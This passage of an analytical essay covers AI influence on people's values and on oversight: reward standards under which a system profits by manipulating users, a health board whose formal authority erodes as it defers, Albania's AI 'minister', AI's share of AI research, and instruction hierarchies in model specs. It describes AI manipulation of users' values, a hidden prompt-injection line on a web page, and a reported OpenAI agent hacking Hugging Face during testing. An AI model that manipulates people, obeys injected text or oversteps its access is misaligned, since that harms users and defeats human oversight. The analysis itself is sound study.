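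Comparing 8 with 5 is also questionable, because the numbers come from two different sets of values. To judge both weeks by her new values, we would need to know how the card player would rate a week with her grandchildren. If she would give it 2, she would prefer the week of cards by 8 to 2. If she would give it 9, she would prefer the week with her grandchildren under both her old values (5 to 1) and her new ones (9 to 8). Even then, an assistant that compared the scores she would give at the end would choose 8 over 5 and turn her into a card player.

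Averaging the two sets of values doesn't avoid the choice either. Take the case in which the card player would rate the week with her grandchildren at 2, and give the old values a weight v between 0 and 1:

- leaving her values alone: 5v + 2(1 − v) = 2 + 3v
- changing them: v + 8(1 − v) = 8 − 7v

These are equal at v = 0.6. The change harms her if v is higher and benefits her if it is lower, so whoever chooses v decides whether the change harms or benefits her.

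Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob originally rates each showing at −100, but once he believes in conspiracies he rates it at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. A system that scores each showing by Bob's values at that moment gets −100 for the first and +100 for each one after that, so by the third showing it has scored more than it would have by doing nothing. After ten showings its total is 800, but by Bob's original values the total is −1,000.

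Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards that a designer might use.

| Standard | Values that judge the outcome | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | The system may hold her to them after she would have outgrown them |
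| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, if they develop just as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | The system may use clickbait that she later resents |
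| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing by every set of values the person could reach. Among those policies, it picks one that no other improves on by some values without being worse by others. Under this rule, the assistant couldn't turn the nurse into a card player, because the result scores 1 by her old values and doing nothing scores 5. It couldn't show Bob any conspiracy material either. But the rule would also stop a tutor from giving a boy a love of mathematics if the boy, as he is now, would hate the lessons enough.

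Judging everything by a person's initial values can also fail her, even though it seems like the obvious protection against manipulation. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. He comes to hate the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because his original self would have wanted that.

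Each of the eight standards either allows undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the system is of little use. The researchers assumed they knew everyone's values and how those values would change, so better data about people wouldn't solve the problem. They also found that changing the story but keeping the same numbers can reverse people's intuitions, making the influence on someone like Bob seem welcome. The model includes how each set of values scores the outcome, but not whether a conspiracy channel or a good teacher caused the change in values.

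The examples are small and invented, and they show only that each of the eight standards can fail, not that no acceptable standard exists. The model also can't directly express a wish about influence itself, such as "I don't mind coming to enjoy cards, but don't trick me into it". Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation, and remain cautiously hopeful because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. But their examples do show that a company can't avoid the question of which preferences "should have authority and legitimacy" by telling its system to give people what they want.

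### Byrnes's case against a principled line

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between counsel and manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that nothing fully settles what a person wants in the long run, and that other people can easily change a person's goals. An adviser who changes someone's goals therefore can't appeal to that person's real goals to show that the change was legitimate.

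Byrnes thinks people ordinarily distinguish persuasion from manipulation by tracing an action back to somebody's free will. If a man presses a button because someone lied to him about what it does, we trace the press to the liar's will and say that the liar manipulated him. This treats a person's will as having no earlier causes, but every desire has causes, including upbringing, hormones and conversations. For an AI system that could predict people very well, honest advice and manipulation would both be inputs with foreseeable effects.

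People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Byrnes points out that the self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*. He fears that a powerful AI system with a goal of its own and a rule against manipulation would gradually shift people's norms towards its goal and class everything it did as helpful counsel.

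He considers several ways of drawing the line and finds none adequate for his purposes:

- The AI could compare what people want with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. But true information also changes what people want, so this would rule out counsel too.
- It could move people only towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this worth considering, but doubts that such reflection has a single result and doesn't know how to train an AI to aim at it.
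- It could supply information without caring what people end up wanting. He sees a lot in this, but thinks an AI can't explain a difficult idea well unless it cares whether the listener understands.
- It could learn from people's judgements of which conversations are good. But the AI could gradually change those judgements.

Byrnes's objection to an indifferent AI seems too quick. A supplier could reward the health board's system when members correctly answer questions about all three programmes, but not for how they vote. The system would then have a reason to explain itself well but no reason to prefer vaccination. Byrnes is right that beliefs and desires are entangled, so good explanations would still move votes. But the system would gain nothing by choosing explanations that moved them in a particular direction.

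A reader called John replied to Byrnes that a useful concept of non-manipulation probably does exist. John argued that a general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones, and that it would stop working if the parts solving them could take over each other's goals. Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts. In his example, someone concentrating on drying a sweater still keeps in mind that she wants to look nice in it. John countered that people often do forget the larger purpose, but he admitted that his argument doesn't identify the concept. Even if he is right about minds, an adviser and a health board may not share a purpose the way the parts of one mind do.

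Byrnes's point about causes proves less than it seems to. Every vote has causes, but only some of those causes make the vote depend on the evidence. If the vaccination figures turn out to be wrong, a member who relied on them will change her mind, whereas a chair who voted out of pride may not. We can make that distinction without believing in an uncaused will. Massimo Renzo's recent account of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, builds on a similar idea. He thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons in order to stop them from responding properly to the reasons they have.

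The distinction helps much less when the influence changes ultimate aims. Suppose the AI system's report leads a member to lower her weight on lives from 0.7 to 0.6. Since research can't determine the weight, it is hard to call the new one faulty or to say which reasons she should have responded to. If the system lied to her or threatened her, we can object to that. But if it moved her with true stories of patients who had to wait, someone who thinks 0.7 was right may call it manipulation, while someone who prefers 0.6 may say it showed her something she had overlooked. Byrnes's argument is strongest for decisions like this, which are also the ones a board has most reason to want to make for itself.

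Some cases are clearly persuasion or clearly manipulation, even though the boundary between them is blurred. Nobody needs a theory to see that the builder wronged Catherine Waller-Edwards, and judges can work with Lord Nicholls's loose standard because they hear each case after the event. Byrnes needs a stricter definition that would still work inside a machine much better than people at finding loopholes. His doubts about such a definition can be justified even if ordinary judgements of manipulation are mostly sound.

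### Tests for a legitimate change of values

The way a change of values came about may show whether it was legitimate, even if the outcome can't. The researcher Nora Ammann defended this approach in the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) and the essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She argues that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. An AI system should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that protected people from all influence would prevent legitimate changes.

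Ammann suggests asking how far the person directed the change herself and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A man comes to love jazz because he suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts for several weeks. A woman comes to love it because she has joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques on its members. They end up with the same taste, but only the man controlled how he acquired it. Someone who grows obsessed with jazz after a video site keeps recommending it falls between these two cases.

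This test deals well with the nurse. Her new passion seems to be her own if the assistant told her about card tournaments, she tried one, and she could easily have gone back to her old routine, but not if the assistant hid her grandchildren's messages. Being able to stop can't be strictly necessary, though, because having children often changes what people care about and can't be reversed. It also isn't enough that someone could stop if she wanted to, since the influence may have removed the wish. Ammann offers her proposal as a starting point and accepts that many cases will be unclear.

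Another possible test is whether the person approved of the influence beforehand. Byrnes thinks people should ideally judge an influence before it happens, because a brainwashed person will be glad of the brainwashing. Giving approval in advance also lets people protect themselves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. When she later asks for a burger, her earlier instruction is a reason to refuse, though it is debatable whether it should override what she wants now.

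However, requiring prior approval lets people reject any influence that conflicts with their existing values. A man raised to despise foreigners might refuse in advance any conversation that would make him like them, even though it might do him a lot of good. People also can't approve in detail of values they don't yet understand, so they can more sensibly approve a method of persuasion. A woman who dislikes opera may agree to hear a friend explain it without knowing whether she will end up liking it.

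Later approval is the weakest of these tests. Bob the conspiracy theorist and the member of the jazz cult both approve of what happened to them. Approval counts for more if the person has spent time away from the influence and heard from people who disagree, but she may still be judging by values the influence gave her. Later regret is better evidence that something went wrong, though it isn't conclusive, because people sometimes regret decisions they made freely.

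One advantage of disclosure is that the system or its supplier can provide it before anyone votes. A report that listed the programmes it had left out would be much less misleading, and a chair who read "this paragraph is here to flatter you" would probably discount the flattery. If a method of influence would stop working once people knew about it, it probably didn't depend on the reasons it offered. But a patient may know why the doctor is sulking and give in anyway, and Lord Nicholls's point about people who fully understand what they are giving away applies here too. Disclosure can also overwhelm people, since few members would read a list of every choice the system made about wording.

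None of these tests is sufficient, but they fail in different cases, so the health board could combine them. Before the AI system reports, the members could agree that it may argue for a programme but may not write different versions for different members. Each member could write down the weight she gives to lives, and the board could require the system to list what it left out. A member whose weight fell from 0.7 to 0.6 would then see the change and could say why. If the board also waited a fortnight before any decision that would be hard to reverse, she could discuss the change with people who hadn't read the report.

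In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and make the development of people's preferences the main concern of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. They collect evidence that preferences come in layers, from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and that people partly construct them by using tools and interacting with others. In their view, a well-designed system would keep changes in a person's values coherent, based on good information and acceptable to her on reflection, and would keep its own influence "bounded against manipulation".

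That is a better aim than satisfying people's current preferences, but it assumes the line that Byrnes thinks nobody can draw. Someone would also have to decide which changes in other people's values a system should encourage. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose. Those institutions usually answer to a government or to parents. A company that did the same for millions of users would need comparable authorisation, even if it never manipulated anyone.

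## Whether the right to decide means anything if advice is always followed

Suppose that over five years the health board has approved the AI system's top proposal at sixty meetings in a row. Members no longer ask for other options. Charities and drug companies that want to change the city's priorities now write to the system's supplier. If the city had automatically adopted the system's top proposals from the start, it would have run the same programmes.

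A defender of the system can argue that it governs the city's health policy because governing means settling what happens. On this view, the board's right to decide is meaningless because it has made no difference to any resident. Similarly, a bill still needs the British monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708, and hardly anyone would say that the king decides what the law is.

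Residents want the board to have the final say because they expect it to protect them. They can fairly ask what protection they are getting, and repeating that obedience doesn't prove a right would be a weak reply.

### A model of formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how someone can keep the right to decide (formal authority) but lose control over what is decided (real authority). For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and the executives in turn often approve whatever their divisions propose. In each case, the subordinates know more than those with formal authority over them.

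In the health board's version of the model, several programmes look alike until someone investigates them. At least one would be disastrous, so an uninformed board would rather do nothing than pick at random. The board becomes informed with probability E, and the adviser with probability e. An informed board picks its own favourite programme. If only the adviser is informed, it proposes its favourite, and the board approves because the proposal is on average better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, the board adopts no programme.

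Say E = 0.2 and e = 0.9. The adviser's choice prevails when the adviser is informed and the board isn't:

(1 − E) × e = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

So the adviser has real authority in 72% of cases, although the board has formal authority in all of them.

How much this costs the board depends on how often the two want the same thing. In a simple version of the model, only two programmes are worth considering. The board's favourite is worth 1 to it and the other is worth nothing. The adviser has the same favourite with probability α, say 0.6. If the board keeps the right to decide, its expected payoff is

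E + (1 − E)eα = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.632

If it gives the right away, an informed adviser simply takes its own favourite, and follows the board's suggestion only when it has no information itself. The board then expects

eα + (1 − e)E = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

Both figures leave out the cost of investigating, which is the same in both cases as long as neither side changes its effort. The right to decide is therefore worth 0.072 to the board, even though the adviser in effect overrides it most of the time. All of that value comes from cases in which both are informed and disagree (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4), because in every other case the city gets the same programme whoever has the right.

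Counting votes would show little about whether the board's right to decide matters. The adviser makes a proposal in 90 cases out of 100 and the board rejects about 7, an approval rate of 92%. The rate reaches 100% if the board never learns anything, but also if the board and the adviser always want the same programme.

| Case | E | α | Proposals approved | Payoff if the board keeps the right | Payoff if it gives it away |
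|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.2 | 0.6 | 92% | 0.632 | 0.56 |
| Board never informed | 0 | 0.6 | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Same favourite every time | 0.2 | 1 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Sixty consecutive approvals fit either of the last two rows. In both, the right to decide is currently worth nothing, but the city does badly in one and well in the other. Suppose an update made the system's favourite match the board's only 60% of the time. A board that studied a fifth of the proposals would start rejecting some, and its right would be worth 0.072 again, but a board that studied none would go on approving everything.

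### Why a board stops checking

So far, E and e have been fixed. Aghion and Tirole are mainly interested in how the two sides choose how hard to work, since the right to decide affects both choices.

A board with no information of its own expects αe from following the adviser, so it gains 1 − αe by becoming informed. With α at 0.6, this gain is 0.7 when the adviser is informed half the time and 0.46 when it is informed 90% of the time. If the adviser were informed 99% of the time and wanted what the board wants 95% of the time, the gain would be only 0.06. So as an AI system gets better and more trustworthy, sensible members have less reason to read its reports closely, and they can end up approving everything without being lazy or gullible.

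The adviser gains from investigating only if the board is likely to accept its proposal, so a board that often interferes discourages the adviser from finding things out. Giving the adviser the right to decide makes it work harder and the board work less, which can leave the board better off. Suppose a human adviser who fears interference is informed with probability 0.5, and the board with probability 0.2. The board then expects 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.44. If handing over the right raised the adviser's probability to 0.9 and lowered the board's to 0.1, the board would expect 0.54 + 0.01 = 0.55, and would also spend less time on the matter.

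That argument for giving up the right to decide is much less convincing for an AI system than for an employee. Software doesn't read fewer studies after the board rejects its proposal, though its supplier might spend less on local data if the board kept ignoring the results. In the model, when the adviser's effort doesn't depend on who has the right, the board never gains by giving it away, because the difference in payoff, Ee(1 − α), can't be negative. A board with no time to investigate does just as well by keeping the right and not using it as it would by giving it away.

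Aghion and Tirole also ask whether a subordinate will help its boss become informed. The subordinate benefits from this only if its payoff from the boss's preferred option, as a share of its payoff from its own preferred option, exceeds e, the probability that the subordinate is itself informed. If that share is 0.6 and e is 0.9, it would rather keep the boss uninformed. A supplier that earns a bonus for every proposal the board accepts would be in much the same position, and would have little reason to write reports that helped members find faults.

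Overload weakens the board further. Suppose members can study two proposals a month properly. If they receive ten, E is 0.2. If the system sends forty, E falls to 0.05, the adviser's choice prevails in 85.5% of cases, and the board's expected payoff per proposal drops from 0.632 to 0.563. Aghion and Tirole reach the odd conclusion that the best-run organisations in their model are always overloaded. A boss can't credibly promise not to interfere, but staff will believe that she is too busy to do so, and they work harder as a result. This benefit, too, depends on having staff who work harder when they expect less interference. An AI system can produce forty proposals almost as easily as ten, and a board that reads them is overloaded without getting any extra initiative from the system.

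Urgency has a similar effect. If the board starts investigating only when a proposal arrives, every week of study delays the programme. The investigation should be briefer when the programme would be useful for a shorter time, and a boss who trusts her adviser enough will approve without investigating. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they have waited for the finished document. An adviser with an unwelcome proposal may therefore want to submit it late, although a boss who realises this might examine late proposals more closely.

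Having nine members doesn't necessarily help. If each gets only a share of the benefit from a good decision, and one member's reading informs them all, each has a reason to leave the reading to the others. But if a member who has read a little would find it very hard to learn much more by reading further, nine readers may learn more between them than one would.

In the model, uninformed people know they are uninformed, but members of a real board may believe they have assessed a proposal when they have only read a fluent summary of it.

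### What people do with an AI system's answers

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from the years around ChatGPT's release. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. This doesn't show that people deferred too much, because a team also does worse when its human member overrules good advice, as a board does if it chooses at random when to disagree with a better judge.

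More recent experiments separate the two mistakes by controlling when the AI is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Most could consult a chatbot as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and they distinguish it from handing a calculator one defined part of a problem.

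In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. People who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, and people who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

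The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, since chance determined who had the chatbot and when it erred. For a board that relies on its veto, the most important finding is that people rejected about one in five faulty answers and one in fourteen correct ones, which suggests a limited ability to tell them apart.

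A second experiment gave half of 485 people 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9% among people with unlimited time and 32.6% among those with the limit. The time-limited group followed 67.4% of the chatbot's correct answers and 72.3% of its faulty ones, but there was no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well people told the two apart. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that in a third experiment, money for right answers and immediate feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20% to 42%. People still accepted more than half of it, and a health board may wait years for feedback on whether a programme worked.

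Shaw and Nave note that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time by design, whereas the health board's system did much better in its ten-year trial. The puzzles also had one correct answer each, and little depended on getting them right. We don't know how often nine elected or appointed people, with weeks to prepare and a public meeting to face, would miss a serious error. But Shaw and Nave's results show that someone can be completely free to reject an answer and still rarely do so when she should.

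### What an unused right still does

At the sixty-first meeting, any five of the nine members can vote for screening, and the finance office will have to pay for it. If the system had the right to decide, those five would have to persuade it or its supplier instead. The members have this power even in years when nobody uses it.

An unused power to refuse can also influence which proposals reach the board, just as a president might send Congress only bills it is likely to pass. Aghion and Tirole call this self-censorship. Perhaps the supplier has adjusted the system to never propose closing a clinic, because the chair said in the first year that she wouldn't accept it. The board's sixty approvals would then partly reflect its own wishes.

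Even an ignorant board can make some use of its right to decide. In a footnote to their model, Aghion and Tirole suppose that one of the serious projects would harm the principal. She doesn't know which one, but she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that the proposal isn't the harmful one. This works only if she can check the proof easily. A board member who knows nothing about vaccines could demand the trial data and have a hospital statistician confirm them in an afternoon. She couldn't do the same with a twenty-year forecast of the city's health.

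The right also determines who has to answer for a decision. Residents can ask the board's members why they chose vaccination, and can vote out the council that appointed them. A supplier might reasonably tell them that it owes explanations only to its customer. The right also determines whose decision residents can challenge. If the board ignored a legal duty to consult the poorest district, a court could set its vote aside and order it to start again. Setting aside only the recommendation would achieve nothing, because the board's vote would still stand.

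These functions explain why the monarch's assent is a poor comparison. Monarchs lost their real power to refuse bills because politicians, judges and eventually the monarchs themselves came to accept that blocking an elected parliament would be wrong, not just because they had approved many bills. Long practice can help to move authority when it turns into a shared rule that the holder must comply. Nobody thinks the health board would do wrong by rejecting the system's next proposal. If people came to think so, they would still need a reason to prefer the system's judgement to the board's. The reason for deferring to Parliament, that voters had elected it, wouldn't apply to the system.

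### When the holder cannot refuse

The right to reverse a decision is worth little to people who could never bring themselves to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss how people might permanently lose influence over the future by handing more and more decisions to AI. They say that delegation alone doesn't amount to such a loss, because people may still have effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The same conditions apply to a health board on a much smaller scale, and it can lose any of them without voting to give them up.

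Members first lose the time to consider each recommendation. If a two-hour meeting has 300 recommendations to approve, they have 24 seconds for each. They could refuse to approve any, but the city's clinics might then have no staff on Monday.

Knowledge takes longer to disappear. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI system became worse at diagnosis without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI to study, whereas calculators and search engines had saved time without that loss. It attributes the difference to the earlier tools leaving the reasoning to the student. Experienced officials, unlike these students, already have the knowledge and may keep it. But a member who joins the board in its fifth year will vote on the system's comparison of three programmes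 without ever having made such a comparison herself.

The board can also lose its alternatives by saving money. After five years it may have dismissed the analysts who used to prepare its options, and the supplier may hold all the data. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which an agent can start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later at a cost. The principal will stop it only if the project is bad enough to justify that cost. Similarly, if changing suppliers would cost the city 3 million, the board will put up with any bias in the rankings that costs less than that, and the supplier could work out this limit too.

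A board in this condition may still have to take the blame. Suppose the city appoints an official to sign every recommendation, and she approves one that wrongly closes a clinic. If she had 24 seconds to review it and no access to the data, blaming her for missing the error is unfair. She may deserve some blame for accepting a job that nobody could do properly, but the managers who designed the job deserve more. Residents were promised protection, and her signature only gives them someone to blame.

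A related difficulty arises in assigning legal liability. Aghion and Tirole report a traditional view that a principal who could have intervened should pay for the harm an agent does if the agent can't pay. They also report a growing view among legal specialists that liability should depend on real authority, so that directors with fewer activities to watch would be liable for more of what went wrong. The second view would protect overworked officials, but it would also let a city reduce its liability by overloading its board. That is a good reason to make the city pay for the harm in any case and to blame individuals only if they had the time and information to prevent it.

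A city could use Shaw and Nave's method to test whether its board was able to refuse proposals. With the members' agreement, an auditor could mix proposals containing a serious error with the real ones, and stop any flawed proposal the members approved before it took effect. If the members caught none out of fifty, the auditor would know that E was close to zero, which she could not have learned from sixty approvals in a row. Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at whom outsiders try to influence. If lobbyists have stopped approaching the members and now approach the supplier's engineers, the engineers probably have real authority.

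If the test went badly, the defender would be correct that the board's formal right to decide didn't answer the residents' complaint. But that wouldn't entitle the system to choose for them. If a ship's captain falls asleep, the autopilot keeps steering but doesn't gain her authority, and the passengers' complaint is that she isn't exercising it. The city council could give the board members fewer decisions and their own analysts, or openly assign some choices to a body able to make them.

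### An AI minister

Albania has the opposite problem, because an AI system holds high office there but it is unclear what it decides. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant on the state's online services portal, as a cabinet member. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he announced that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely corruption-free. The government gave no details of how people would oversee it.

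A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), which draws on a report from the Spanish news agency EFE. Officials had only just drafted the technical specifications, and nobody had named a person legally responsible for Diella's actions. The matter had also gone to the Constitutional Court. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a fuller version of the same report, adds that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. An expert quoted there called Diella an ordinary electronic service with a human face and thought a named person should be legally responsible for it.

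Diella's face belongs to the actress Anila Bisha. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that she had agreed to lend her image to the portal's assistant, but not to a minister, and that she is suing for €1 million. A court in Tirana declined to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to go ahead. Bisha says strangers now call her Diella and think she is a member of the government. The title of minister may have given Diella no more power over tenders than this mistake gives Bisha.

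Rama still stands by the idea. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Diella had been created to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Albania's public broadcaster was still using the title on 17 November, when Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reported that "Minister Diella" had presented a new model of centralised procurement. At the presentation Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would concentrate on a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he expected the two to have "much greater control over the process" and promised that anyone with concerns could check it manually.

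If officials come to approve whichever bid the two systems rank first, the systems will have real authority over Albanian contracts, with or without a minister's title. Manual checks would help a losing company find a mistake. The company would then need to know which official could cancel the award, and whether that official had the time and knowledge to do it.

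## Who sets the goals when AI does much of the work

AI research is a better-documented case than Albanian procurement. AI systems now do a large share of the work at the companies that make them, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on this in September 2026. If doing most of the work gave a worker the right to choose the work's aims, these systems would have a strong claim to set the direction of AI research.

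### What the companies' figures measure

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company, people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

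Two of OpenAI's figures are relevant to that claim. The company sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

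Both figures fit what OpenAI says about its priorities, but they are weak evidence of who chose the goals. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and a decision takes very few of them. Suppose an agent writes two million tokens of code in a week and 500 tokens advising the team to drop a line of research. The advice is 0.025% of its output but could redirect the team for months. The count of interventions has a similar flaw, because correcting a file path and changing the purpose of an experiment each count as one intervention.

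Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the levels of Anthropic's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

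"Leads" is a misleading word for this, because the person who writes the prompt still supplies the aim. A builder who puts up a clinic from a one-page brief does most of the work, but he didn't decide that the town needed a clinic. Only the definition of AL5 includes choosing the problem. At that level, the system would find a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution. If Claude suggested most of Anthropic's research problems while people approved each one and supervised the work, it would not have reached AL5, and the 26% figure would not measure its influence on the agenda.

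Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Even a perfect rater would have trouble telling who set a goal, because records seldom show where an idea came from. If a researcher asks Claude what to try next and then posts its suggestion as her plan, the record shows her setting the priority.

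Many tradeoffs also arise within a task. An agent told to make a training run more stable may have to decide how much speed to give up, how many times to repeat an experiment and which failures to report. People can check only some of these choices. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday, so a researcher who only reviewed their work would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it.

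Agents can shift priorities without recommending anything, by making some kinds of research easier. A question that an agent can test overnight starts to look better than one that needs a month of thought. OpenAI's data contain a rough parallel. In August the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, to more secure environments. Within a week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers were responding to a rule, but they might respond in much the same way when agents make some work easier.

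Anthropic published one number that reflects a tradeoff between aims. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The index doesn't show who chose that share, or whether anyone considered a larger one. Anthropic could learn more by having research teams write down their priorities before they consult Claude, then comparing those priorities with what the teams do.

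Outside evidence suggests that people still make the main choices. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He admits that Anthropic redacted a lot of the report, which makes METR's work harder to check.

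That conclusion is about what AI can do at the end of 2026, and it may not hold for long. The companies' rules about whose instructions count don't depend on it.

### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document last revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within OpenAI's limits and the developers' directions.

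OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels of authority. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are system rules, which OpenAI can adjust, then instructions from developers, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, as defaults that a model may drop when the context suggests it should. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new version with its predecessor and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

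Quoted passages, attached files and the output of tools such as web searches have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. Someone with authority can change this by telling the model, in her own words, to follow the instructions in a particular file. The authority she delegates this way cannot exceed her own.

Suppose the health board's AI system reads a vaccine manufacturer's web page that contains a hidden line telling AI systems to rank vaccination first, and the system might obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it has redirected many AI systems. Under OpenAI's default, such text can still redirect a system, but a system that follows it has made a mistake, because the manufacturer had no right to instruct it. OpenAI had to build this difference between influence and authority into its product because a model that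 obeyed whatever influenced it would be useless to its owner.

OpenAI also limits how a model may act on its own view of a user's goals. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company warns that a model which privately decides what a user "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for the user's. The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

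In one example that Infobae describes, a model helping someone compare job offers may base its tradeoff weights on a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. The health board's system could likewise print its weight on lives, 0.6, at the top of the report with an invitation to change it.

The rules are stricter when a model acts for someone. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a business trip to London for which the model must first propose limits, such as a $4,000 budget, and then stay within them even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user tells the model to use any means to get an airline to cancel a $150 change fee. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. It must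 admit failure and ask whether the user will pay.

All this describes OpenAI's aims. The company concedes that its current models don't fully reflect the new document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The article also notes that the revision followed the disclosure that an autonomous OpenAI agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

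### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution and published a long new version in January 2026. It relies more on character and judgement than OpenAI's document does, but its approach to whose instructions count is similar. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order. The order isn't strict, because operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Emails, documents and search results are not principals, so Claude should treat instructions in them as information.

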